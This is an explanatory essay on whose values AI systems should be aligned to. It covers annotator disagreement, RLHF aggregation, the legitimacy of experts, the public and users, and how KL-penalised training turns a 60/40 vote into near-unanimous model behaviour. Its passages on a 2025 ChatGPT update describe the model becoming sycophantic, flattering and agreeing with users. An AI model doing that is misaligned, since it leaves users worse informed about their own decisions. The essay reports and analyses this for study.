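# Whose Values an AI System Should Represent: Disagreement, Demographic Proxies and Self-Described Values

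## Why does a model have to choose between people who disagree?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. This makes them fluent, but after this stage alone they will also reproduce the insults and bad advice in that text. Developers therefore train them again on people's judgments about which answers are better. This second round is a large part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want. But people want different things. Two careful judges can disagree about the same answer, and the finished model still has to behave in some way.

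Suppose a social media company is building a moderation filter to remove offensive posts. It shows a joke about religion to ten annotators (people recruited to judge texts or AI outputs, also called raters or labellers in some papers) and asks each whether the joke is offensive. Six say yes and four say no. The filter must still remove the joke, leave it up or hide it behind a warning, and whichever it does will apply to everybody.

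### How judgments get into a model

The standard way to train a chatbot on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026) divides into four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. First, annotators compare several of a model's outputs for the same request and rank them by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if more than one annotator has judged the same outputs, the developer combines their answers, perhaps by majority vote. Any rule that turns several people's judgments into one label, score or decision is a form of aggregation. Third, the developer uses the results to train a reward model, a separate model that can score any output, including ones that no person has read. Fourth, the developer uses those scores to train the language model itself, making high-scoring outputs more likely.

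Companies collect annotators' preferences in different ways. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys what five companies have published about their models and describes two early methods. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI showed annotators four to nine responses at a time and had them rate each one from 1 to 7 before ranking the set. The same year, Anthropic had annotators chat with a model and pick the better of two replies at each turn. Both companies discarded some of the data that showed indecision. OpenAI dropped ties, and Anthropic kept only the comparisons in which the annotator had more than the faintest preference.

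Likewise, a majority vote of six to four would label the joke "offensive", just as a vote of ten to nothing would. The company could keep more information by recording the 60% instead, but the filter would still need a cut-off that puts 60% on one side or the other.

Unlike a filter, a chatbot can ask users what sort of humour they like. But someone who types "tell me a joke about religion" and nothing else will get this joke, a milder one or a refusal. A model's default behaviour is what it does when the user hasn't said how it should behave, and the developer sets it for everyone at once. Courts are in a similar position. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) point out in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that a court must issue one binding ruling even when its judges split, although it can publish the dissent alongside. Coyne cites Gordon and colleagues, who worked on classifiers for toxic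 comments and wrote in 2022 that no classifier can make every user happy, so "we have to make a choice".

Newer training methods still require that choice. Some skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. Others replace most of the annotators with a second AI model, which judges outputs against written principles. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, argues that this second approach moves the important decisions from annotators to the judging model and whoever writes its prompts.

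### Who the annotators are

The ten people who judged the joke are mostly not the people who will see it on the platform. Likewise, the annotators who shape a chatbot are usually not its users, the people who work or talk with the finished product.

The pools of annotators can be very small. OpenAI hired 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Chalkidis reports that 53% of them were in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, three quarters were under 35, and about nine in ten had a degree. OpenAI selected them partly for agreeing with its own researchers; Coyne reports a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. Anthropic's annotators in 2022 all lived in the United States, and 68% were White. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* reports that Peking University relied on 28 people for a widely used safety dataset.

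Recruiting more people is not enough to fix this. More than 13,000 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant, an open project to collect training conversations, but 89% of its annotators identified as male, and their median age was 26. ChatGPT's users differ from this group. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* (2026) charts messages by age group in 111 countries, and in OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) people with typically feminine names made up over half of the users whose gender the company could infer. Users under 35 still sent the largest share of messages, so the age mismatch is smaller than the annotators' median age might suggest, though older users' share was growing.

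Today's annotators are hard to compare with today's users because the detailed figures for the big commercial models date from 2022. Chalkidis found no information on how OpenAI hired or prepared annotators for GPT-4 and its successors. Companies still use annotators. Anthropic states in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that workers from outside data platforms help through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The paragraph on these workers covers their pay and working conditions but gives no figures on where they live or their backgrounds.

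Users sometimes supply the judgments themselves. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this change, along with others that had each looked beneficial, may have helped make the model sycophantic, or too eager to flatter and agree. Training on users' feedback removes the gap between annotators and the people who use the model, but the clicks can still be a poor training signal.

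### Mistakes, unclear questions and differing values

The six-to-four split could have several causes. One of the ten may have clicked the wrong button, or reached the joke at the end of a long shift and barely read it. Others may have interpreted the question differently, with one person considering whether she was offended, another whether a believer would be, and a third guessing what the company's rules were. And some will have read carefully and understood the question in the same way, but still disagreed because they differ over whether sacred things deserve protection from ridicule.

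Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, count disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines as noise, meaning unwanted variation that hides the true label. Practice rounds, short tasks and small pilot studies reduce it. They count disagreement that comes from people's own beliefs and experience as signal, which should be recorded and analysed. As an example, they imagine annotators sorting sentences into factual statements about religion and evaluative religious speech. "Easter is a Christian holiday" should be easy to label, and so should a claim about which religions are the most peaceful. But a sentence that pities some suffering men and ends "Bless them!" could reasonably go either way. Kraus and Kroll predict, but did not test, that annotators' labels for it would depend on where they live and who they are.

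A developer can try to force agreement by defining every term. Kraus and Kroll retell a cautionary story about researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who classified television programmes by how violent they were and concentrated on getting their annotators to agree. The annotators did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have recognised as a description of violence.

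Whether a dissenting vote is a mistake also depends on what the company asked for. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, distinguish projects that prescribe one detailed definition from projects that let annotators use their own interpretation. Suppose the guidelines count a joke as offensive only if it demeans believers, and this one just pokes fun at a ritual. Then the six who said yes were wrong, even if they were in the majority. If the company wanted the annotators' own opinions, nobody was wrong. Prescribing a definition still means choosing between people, because somebody has to write it.

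Some projects are clear about which of these they want. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a 2025 paper on a preference dataset with 3,603 annotators in five countries, reports that annotators had to judge by their own opinion and ignore what "the company or others might value". InstructGPT's annotators had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne objects that a person given this instruction cannot tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words, and suspects that such vagueness partly explains why annotators so often disagree.

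### How much disagreement is error?

The best evidence on preference data comes from *Diverging Preferences*, for which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets built mainly from real requests to chatbots. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each compared by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators scoring each response separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as divergent when annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divergent, or a little over 30% of the two combined.

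HelpSteer2's annotators all lived in the United States, so its 24% disagreement rate arose within one country. Some of the disagreement was strong. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

Xu and colleagues cite this study for the claim that fewer than 25% of the disagreements are pure annotation error, but the original figures do not quite support that wording. Zhang and colleagues reported that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified request influenced over 75% of disagreements. One disagreement can have several causes, so the shares in their table add up to around 160%. Their "errors" category, at 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, covers faults in the AI's responses, such as invented facts, that some annotators missed or took less seriously than others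 did. It is not a count of annotators' mistakes. The samples were also small. The researchers worked out their categories on 100 disagreements from each dataset, then three of them coded 50 more from each, with only moderate agreement (about 0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). It seems safe to conclude that most of the disagreement is not carelessness, but "under a quarter" is too exact.

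Much of the disagreement is about style or unclear requests rather than deep values. Length was the most common cause in both datasets, at 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. When asked whether gold or silver makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another 53, and people differed over which answer they liked. Formatting played a part in 20% of the MultiPref cases and 32% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and unclear requests accounted for about a fifth in each. Disputes closer to the religious joke, such as which of two ways of declining a loaded question was better, made up 20% of the MultiPref sample and none of the HelpSteer2 sample. The amount of moral conflict in a dataset evidently depends on what people asked the chatbot.

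### From noise to information

For most of the history of language technology, researchers would have treated the four dissenters as a defect in the data. Xu and colleagues trace this habit to early tasks such as labelling parts of speech, where experts assumed there was one correct answer and treated disagreement as error. From the 1990s, the work moved on to subjects like hate speech and used large crowds of annotators, who disagreed more. Researchers kept the data tidy by taking the majority vote, but they continued to find systematic disagreement, even in tasks that had looked objective, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In 2022 Barbara Plank proposed the name "human label variation" for legitimate differences between annotators, as distinct from misclicks and misread instructions.

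HelpSteer2 first left out items with high disagreement and published only average scores, but soon afterwards released the individual ratings.

Many researchers now want to use such data for pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI systems to serve people with differing values instead of averaging those values into one set. Xu and colleagues go further, arguing that developers should preserve variation as an end in itself (the *Selbstzweck* of their title), whether or not it improves a model's performance. That is a moral position, which counting disagreements cannot establish. Kraus and Kroll object to treating every label as equally valid, because labelling data always contains some noise. Keeping the four dissenting votes gives the company with the filter a better picture of its annotators, but the company must still decide what to do with the joke.

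### What a vote says about a value

A judgment is one answer about one item, such as "this joke is offensive." A preference is a more general leaning that shows up across many judgments, such as favouring gentle humour over mockery. A value is something a person considers important and would give as a reason, such as the belief that nobody should be humiliated for their faith.

Writers on alignment often fail to distinguish between the different things a model could be aligned to. Kirk and colleagues note that "alignment" may refer to revealed preferences (what people's choices show), stated preferences (what people report) or idealised preferences (roughly, what people would want with better information and time to reflect). Chalkidis complains that developers present fairly narrow goals for a commercial service as universal "human values". The InstructGPT researchers more carefully described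 their model as aligned to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people".

The difference matters for the ten votes because the same answer can come from different values. The six who said yes may include a believer who thinks mocking the sacred is wrong in itself, and an atheist who has no such objection but worries about a minority that is already a target of abuse. If the joke mocked the country's largest church instead, the atheist might vote no. People with similar values can also give different answers. A second believer, just as devout, might vote no because she thinks a strong faith can take a joke. The April 2025 ChatGPT update raises a similar doubt about clicks, since a person who gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up may still not want an adviser who flatters them.

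A single judgment is weak evidence of what a person values. The company can't determine from the ten votes who has a claim to be represented in its decision: the ten people who happened to take the job, the platform's users, the believers the joke is about, or the company itself, which has to answer for the filter. It also can't determine how a system could learn what any of those people value when each annotator has given only a yes or a no.

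## Whose judgment should count?

The company with the moderation filter could let its own policy staff decide about the religious joke, since it owns the product. It could ask people who know things the staff don't and so may be right, such as scholars of religion or believers who have been mocked with similar jokes. It could ask a few hundred people who resemble the population as a whole, since the public has to live with the result. Or it could let each user set their own filter, since the user is the one who sees what it lets through.

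The choice of whose judgment to use measurably changes the finished model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained copies of seven fairly small models on ratings from different groups of Americans and Germans. The models' scores for toxicity or emotional awareness differed by roughly three to five percentage points depending on which group supplied the ratings.

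### Three jobs an annotator can have

Developers seldom explain why an annotator's opinion should carry any weight. Coyne distinguishes three possible reasons, and calls them extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, annotators stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. They should answer as they think the designers would, and the designers can freely overrule them. Under evidence, an annotator's answer is a reason to believe something, so a designer who disagrees can't simply ignore it. The answer may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a medical claim is true, or about a community, such as whether most people in it would take offence. Under authority, annotators have the standing to settle the matter. Their decision gives the developer a reason to follow it even if the developer thinks it is wrong, much as the losing side in an election has a reason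 to accept the result.

Coyne suggests that annotators gain that kind of authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the company consents, at least implicitly, to their having the final say. They then work as a "mini-legislature". One might object that the company still hires the annotators and writes their questions. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then leave them alone. The comparison is fair as long as the company does leave the annotators alone.

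The three roles lead to different ways of running the work:

| Annotators' role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare with the designers' own answers, or with one another | One verdict, such as a majority vote |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | "Given what you know, is this true?" | See whether annotators agree | Usually one verdict |
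| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Neither agreement nor the designers' answers will do | Record the share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Neither agreement nor the designers' answers will do | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

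Agreement between annotators is a common test of quality, and it makes sense when they are all trying to find the same answer. But when they are supposed to represent a divided population, near-perfect agreement probably means the company has recruited people who are too alike.

The meaning of the six-to-four vote on the joke also depends on the annotators' role. If they are extending the staff's judgment, the company can treat the four dissenters as noise. If they are evidence about the community, the 60% figure is the finding. If they have authority to decide, the six may have settled the question, though Coyne notes that majority rule is easiest to defend when the losers have other chances to win. A small religious group that loses every vote about jokes at its expense doesn't have those chances.

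### InstructGPT and its researchers

OpenAI's researchers were unusually frank in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT about whose judgment they used. In a passage that Coyne quotes, they wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to OpenAI's. They wrote the annotators' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also screened annotator applicants for agreement with the researchers and scored them on how well they handled sensitive requests.

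This is extension, and by that standard the screening was sensible. An unrepresentative pool was sensible too, since annotators who resemble the designers will probably copy their judgments better. Critics who complain that the 40 contractors did not represent humanity are objecting to the choice of extension itself.

The same year, Anthropic instead let its annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not screen them for agreement, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne classes this as evidence. But Anthropic also kept a chat channel for discussing hard cases, so some of the researchers' own opinions still influenced the annotators.

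### Why authority and extension do not mix

Coyne argues that a company can't have both the legitimacy of a public panel and control over what the panel decides. A panel has authority only because it represents the public independently of the company's wishes, and the usual methods for making a panel extend the company's own judgment destroy that independence. Suppose the company recruits 500 people at random to judge religious jokes, then drops the 150 who disagree most often with its policy staff. The remaining 350 are no longer a random sample of the public. Training the panel on the staff's "correct" answers, or overruling it when it departs from them, has much the same effect.

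If the company then announces that the public approved its filter, it shifts part of the blame for a decision it controlled onto the public. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", a term Rubel, Castro and Pham introduced in 2019 for a similar way of shifting blame using information technology.

Extension and evidence usually conflict too, since annotators can't aim both at what the designers think and at what is true. The exception is when the designers want annotators to aim at something other than the designers' own views. If company policy is to remove whatever most users find offensive, annotators carry out that policy by reporting what most users find offensive. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne borrows an example from the political philosopher David Estlund: people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to reach the truth and because the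 court picked the jurors at random.

### Testing the roles on four cases

Coyne recommends a separate annotation process for each kind of question and works through four examples. In each example, the choice of process is plausible but doesn't resolve the whole case.

Coyne assigns tone to extension, perhaps with some evidence about what customers like, because there is no correct answer to whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and the company owns the product. That seems right for exclamation marks but less so for flattery, as the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 showed. A warm, agreeable tone can leave someone worse informed about their own business plan or marriage, in which case tone is not only the company's concern.

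For questions about a medication dose, Coyne treats annotators' judgments as evidence about the facts, arguing that designers know no more than annotators do. But ordinary annotators don't know the correct dose either, so this argument supports asking pharmacists, as Coyne's own advice on expertise would suggest. Even pharmacists can only say whether the dose is correct. Whether the chatbot should give it to somebody who sounds suicidal is a separate and partly moral question.

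Coyne's example of offensiveness is a chatbot repeating offensive words from popular songs. Here the annotators provide evidence about community standards, but it is hard to decide which community to use. Fans of the music, the people the words insult and the country as a whole may give three different answers, and a survey can't determine which matters most.

The hardest case is political: whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Coyne accepts that the question has a factual answer but leaves the choice of whether to give it to authority, because refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy. It would be better to separate who won from whether a chatbot should say so. Who won is a matter of evidence, and no panel can change it. A panel could have some authority over when chatbots should stay out of politics, but a majority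 that voted to have them withhold an established election result would be using that authority badly. Coyne says that authority need not be unlimited but doesn't say where the limit would fall in this case. It is also unclear which public should vote, since people all over the world ask about American elections.

Somebody must also decide what to do when the answers conflict, for instance when an accurate statement is also offensive. Coyne concedes this, and says that designers, evidence or an authoritative panel must determine how to weigh the values against each other.

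### What the user can claim

Extension, evidence and authority are all roles for annotators. The user has none of them.

The case for the user rests on autonomy. Adults are generally entitled to run their own lives, including what they read or laugh at in private. If a woman wants crude jokes about her own religion, neither the company's staff nor a panel of strangers has an obvious right to forbid them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, tentatively suggests that people who didn't know what position they would hold in society would still want opportunities for human control over AI, because they would know they had their own lives to lead. Users also know things that annotators can't, such as why they asked and whether they want comfort or criticism.

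But Gabriel notes that what people ask for or choose may not be in their interest. They may be addicted or lack information. Gabriel also cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may become reconciled to having little. An assistant that faithfully served their reduced wishes would help keep them in hardship.

A defender of autonomy can answer that these are reasons for the assistant to inform people and ask them questions, but not for somebody else to choose for them. That is a good answer as long as the choice would harm only the user.

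Often the user isn't the only person affected. Someone may want crude jokes to post under a classmate's photographs. Gabriel points out that people have preferences about how others live, including their sexuality, and sometimes want to see others hurt. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) therefore treats alignment as a relationship between four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. On this view, a system that harms society by favouring its user is badly aligned, even if the user is satisfied.

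John Stuart Mill's harm principle lets people do as they like unless they harm someone else. It works well for the bullied classmate but less well for the joke on the public platform, because the annotators may disagree about whether ridiculing a religion harms its believers. Users can have the final say when no one else is harmed, but they can't be the only ones who decide what counts as harm.

The developer also remains involved when users choose for themselves. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) observes that the developer chose every feature the user deals with and can revise it later. It proposes that when users have come to rely on an assistant over a long period, its developer should have a fiduciary duty to act in their interest, as a trustee does. Without a duty of this kind, a company could offer users a dozen settings and design all of them for its own benefit.

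### Can anyone be an expert on right and wrong?

Most people will defer to a pharmacist about a dose, but moral questions are different, as Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*. One of their examples is MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist. The ethicist rated how far each possible response to a case met four duties, including respect for the patient's autonomy, and picked the right response. The program then generalised to new cases, but it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

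Choosing between the two ethicists would require a way to find out which was right. Schuster and Kilov note that a biopsy can settle a disagreement between two dermatologists about a mole. No comparable test exists for whether it is wrong to mock the sacred.

The philosopher Peter Singer, whom Schuster and Kilov quote, thinks that people who know the moral arguments and have time to study them should reach sound conclusions more often than people who don't. This may well be true, but it gives no way to tell which of two such people is right when they disagree.

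Relying on a crowd's judgment seems to avoid the problem. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, applies when people choose independently between a right and a wrong answer. If each is right more than half the time, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its reliability approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

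When each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. If each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 2%. Schuster and Kilov imagine a society that glorifies youth, where most people wrongly believe that self-driving cars should endanger the old to protect the young. Collecting more votes there would make the majority more likely to choose the wrong answer. Schuster and Kilov claim only that a reasonable person could think this belief is wrong. Real voters also influence one another, which further limits how well the theorem applies to them.

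Steingrüber and Baum (2025) add in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that the theorem doesn't favour the public over specialists. It also applies to a panel made up only of experts, which will do better if its members are more reliable and judge independently.

People exposed to a harm have a stronger and more modest claim. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the theory that people's social position affects what they can know. A member of a targeted minority may recognise an apparently mild punchline as the phrase that strangers shout at her in the street. Without needing to be an expert on morality, she is reporting a likely consequence that the policy staff had missed, and others can check whether she is right. Such knowledge is a reason to recruit a varied pool of annotators, even where strict proportions would leave a small group with one seat in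 a hundred. It is less certain whether one member of a group can stand for the rest, which is the idea behind descriptive representation.

Expert and public judgment can also be combined. Steingrüber and Baum describe an arrangement in which the public says which considerations matter, and experts add any that people have overlooked or veto bad ones. This uses skills that ethicists plausibly have more of, such as spotting a gap in an argument, without treating them as infallible. The veto would need limits to keep experts from controlling the outcome again.

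### Fair principles instead of correct ones

Gabriel argues for starting with principles that people could accept as fair while continuing to disagree about morality, rather than with a search for the correct moral theory. Even someone who had found the correct theory could not expect to convince everyone else with evidence and argument, because people who think carefully and in good faith still reach different beliefs about how to live. The philosopher John Rawls called this the fact of reasonable pluralism. Building one group's beliefs into a powerful AI system would impose them on everyone else. Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles.

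One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people support for different reasons. Human rights are the obvious candidate. Some people defend them because they believe life is sacred, others because human rights reduce suffering. But the most widely accepted rights are prohibitions on things like violence, which give a moderator little help in judging a joke, and support falls as more ambitious rights are added. Lists of AI principles have a similar weakness. Gabriel cites a 2019 analysis of 84 documents, the largest share written by companies, which converged on ideas such as fairness and privacy but disagreed about what they meant.

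Another approach is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society or their own moral beliefs. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested a version of it with 2,508 participants across five studies. Participants who didn't know their own position more often chose principles for AI that put the worst-off first, and more often endorsed their choice on reflection. The researchers attribute this to greater concern with fairness, not to politics or attitudes to risk. But participants still know their own religion, so the method is more promising for questions about who benefits from AI than for questions about blasphemy.

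The third approach is to combine people's views or hold a vote. Gabriel accepts that voting can confer legitimacy, but warns that no method of combining individual rankings satisfies every reasonable-looking condition. People would also have to decide who votes, and whether they vote as individuals or as countries.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, develop the idea into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They reject two popular answers, that AI should do what its user intends and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both answers leave too much undecided, and that both offer the wrong kind of justification because neither gives enough weight to the need to justify an AI system's conduct to the people it affects. They would instead align AI with whatever principles a fair process produces.

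This brings in people an annotation project can easily miss. The believer, the comedian, the user and the company all have some claim on how the filter treats the joke, whether or not they rated anything, but their claims need not be equal. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's 2020 paper, adopts the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. A believer who gets threats after such jokes circulate has a stronger claim than someone who would have briefly enjoyed the joke.

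People who disagree about morality may also disagree about fairness, which is a problem for Gabriel's approach. A believer who thinks God forbids blasphemy may not accept that any human process, however fair, can permit it. A defender of the approach can reasonably reply that people need to agree only about fairness, and that they often accept elections they lose. But the approach won't persuade everyone, because it requires people to treat others as free and equal, which is already a moral commitment, although a widely shared one.

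### Are annotators really voting?

Schuster and Kilov accept that a fair procedure can give people a political reason to live with a decision they think wrong, but they deny that existing training methods are such procedures. Suppose the public disagrees about whether a history of substance abuse should lower someone's place on the waiting list for a donor organ. In a referendum, people can debate a stated rule, vote on it and see how the votes decided it. Annotators who judge hundreds of separate cases for an AI system don't discuss a rule, don't know what rule the system will learn and can't tell how their answers affected it. The objection also applies to RLHF and seriously weakens Coyne's authority model, because someone who picks the better of two chatbot replies isn't voting in any ordinary sense.

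Steingrüber and Baum call this a misunderstanding. They say RLHF is a technique for putting values into a system, and a developer can use it whether experts or the public chose those values. This is right in principle. A representative assembly could debate and write the rules on religious jokes, as some public consultations on AI have tried to do, and annotators could then apply them. But in that case the authority would belong to the assembly, and the annotators would be extending its judgment instead of the company's. Where no assembly or expert panel has decided anything, the annotators do end up choosing the values through their ratings, so Schuster and Kilov's objection still holds.

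### Why should a company give up control?

Coyne recognises that a developer has a property-based claim to decide its model's values, since it owns the model, has a reputation to protect and perhaps has a free-speech interest in what the model says under its name. This is a good argument about tone and house style, but it gets weaker as other people start to bear the harms. Schuster and Kilov compare a driver who swerves to save himself with a fleet of self-driving cars that always protect their passengers by endangering pedestrians. The fleet makes the danger to pedestrians systematic, and its manufacturer has in effect made a traffic policy for people who never bought its cars.

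Another argument for letting designers make the decisions is that everybody then knows whom to blame. Coyne warns that handing decisions to annotators spreads the responsibility and could leave nobody accountable for harm. David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini likewise recommend, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Resnik & Hosseini on Debatable Alignment* (2026), that humans who have the means to oversee AI systems stay responsible for important decisions. But someone can be accountable for a decision without making it alone. The law could hold a company liable for its filter even if a public panel set the rules, since the company chose to set up the panel and sell the product.

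The argument from legitimacy supports the opposite conclusion. Steingrüber and Baum start from the fact that nobody can prove contested norms correct. Such a proof would justify applying the norms to everybody. Without one, giving people a say in the rules they live under is meant to provide the justification. However, the argument holds only if an AI system's alignment coerces people illegitimately, and if a democratic procedure can correct this but experts cannot.

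By this test, a chatbot that refuses to tell a joke hardly coerces a user who can open another app. A system that ranks patients for a kidney is much more coercive because the patients can't go elsewhere. The case for public authority therefore grows with the stakes and with the difficulty of avoiding the system. The moderation filter falls somewhere in between, and closer to the kidney-ranking system if the platform is where a whole community talks.

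Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the call for more people to take part directly in more decisions about AI, from its design to its deployment. He raises five objections, the first of which is that the call rests on weak grounds. He would rather rely on existing political institutions than add another layer of governance. This alternative has considerable merit, because elections, courts and opposition parties already check legislatures but not panels of annotators. People with spare time and strong opinions may also dominate any process that depends on volunteers.

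Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, describe eight "traps", which they consider plausible but mistaken arguments against democratisation. Schuster and Kilov's point about scale is the most direct reply to Himmelreich. Software can control every movement of every car, while a transport department can only make and enforce traffic laws. Similarly, Parliament may pass a law on religious hatred, but it won't decide how a chatbot should handle each of the thousands of jokes that are legal. Existing institutions can set the outer limits and decide who is liable, but somebody still has to choose within those limits, and Himmelreich's argument gives the company no special right to do so.

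### Does it matter whether there are moral facts?

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, and anti-realists deny this. Realists might therefore favour experts, and anti-realists might favour votes. Coyne says that choosing between the roles is in effect a metaethical question, one about the nature of morality itself. Gabriel says that the problem is political, not metaphysical. He argues that in practice developers can only align AI with people's beliefs about value, and that they have reasons to do so even if no moral facts underlie those beliefs, such as that shared values help people cooperate.

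Only a moral realist can treat annotators as evidence about what is really right, or use Condorcet's theorem to defend a moral vote, because the theorem assumes that there is a correct answer. Steingrüber and Baum point out that this is awkward for some defenders of democracy, who appeal to the theorem but also argue that we need democracy because we can't be sure that such answers exist. An anti-realist can still use annotators as evidence about medication doses, likely harms and what a community believes.

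Beyond that, the difference between realists and anti-realists is smaller. A realist who thinks there is a truth about blasphemy still has no agreed way to find out who knows it, and has to live with people who disagree. An anti-realist also has to justify democracy, because if there are no moral facts, it isn't a moral fact that everyone deserves a say. The anti-realist has to defend equal votes as something that people value or can agree on.

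Realists and anti-realists both also have reason to keep the rules open to change. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since people in the past accepted serious injustices as normal. A realist will see a later change as correcting a mistake, while an anti-realist may see only a change in people's values but will still want a filter that can be changed with them.

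## What happens when disagreeing judgments are combined into one training signal?

In RLHF, a company turns the judgments it collects into a reward, a single number for each output that the model learns from. The standard calculation reflects how annotators split between two outputs, but the training that follows can leave the minority with almost no influence on the model's behavior.

### From votes to rewards

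Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things by pairwise comparison. Each output i gets a score rᵢ, and the chance that an annotator prefers output i to output j depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible.

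Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a joke about religion, and 60% of annotators prefer a sharp joke to a mild one. The formula matches this split when the sharp joke's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Anyone who knows this gap can calculate the 60% from it, so the scores still preserve the size of the minority.

The reward gap of 0.405 can't be used to determine why annotators split. It would be the same if every annotator picked the sharp joke six times in ten or if 60% always picked it and 40% never did. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' answers but isn't given to the reward model. This usually includes the annotator's identity, because developers pool the votes anonymously.

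### How 60% becomes 98%

The minority loses its influence in the next step, when the developer trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring outputs. A chatbot that maximised its reward would tell the sharp joke every time, even though that joke scores only slightly higher. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that a split of 51 to 49 would be enough to produce this result.

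Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They train the chatbot to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the starting model was equally likely to tell either joke and β is 0.1, the odds of the sharp joke become e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58 to 1. The chatbot tells it about 98% of the time.

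With a β of 1, the model would have told the sharp joke 60% of the time, matching the annotators. A smaller β exaggerates majorities. At 0.1, a 51 to 49 vote becomes a split of roughly 60 to 40 in the model's outputs. The result also depends on the starting model. If it had told the sharp joke 1% of the time, training with a β of 0.1 would have raised this to only 37%, although most annotators preferred that joke.

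These figures describe training that reaches the best solution. Stopping early reduces the effect, but Xiao and colleagues argue that it can't remove the bias, because the target itself is biased. They call the extreme case "preference collapse" and say it can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They propose replacing the usual penalty with a bonus for varied output, which makes 60/40 the best solution. In tests on two small models, this reduced the mismatch between the model's behaviour and the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%.

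It makes sense for a chatbot's answers to match a 60/40 split among annotators when the 40% have a legitimate preference, but not when they are wrong. If 40% pick a wrong dose of a medicine, the chatbot shouldn't give a wrong dose four times in ten, but the reward model can't distinguish this case from a legitimate difference in preference.

### Three possible answers

With only two outputs, a reward model gives the higher score to the one most annotators prefer, but this may not hold with three or more. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled preference learning ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. This amounts to ranking outputs by their average win rate against all the others.

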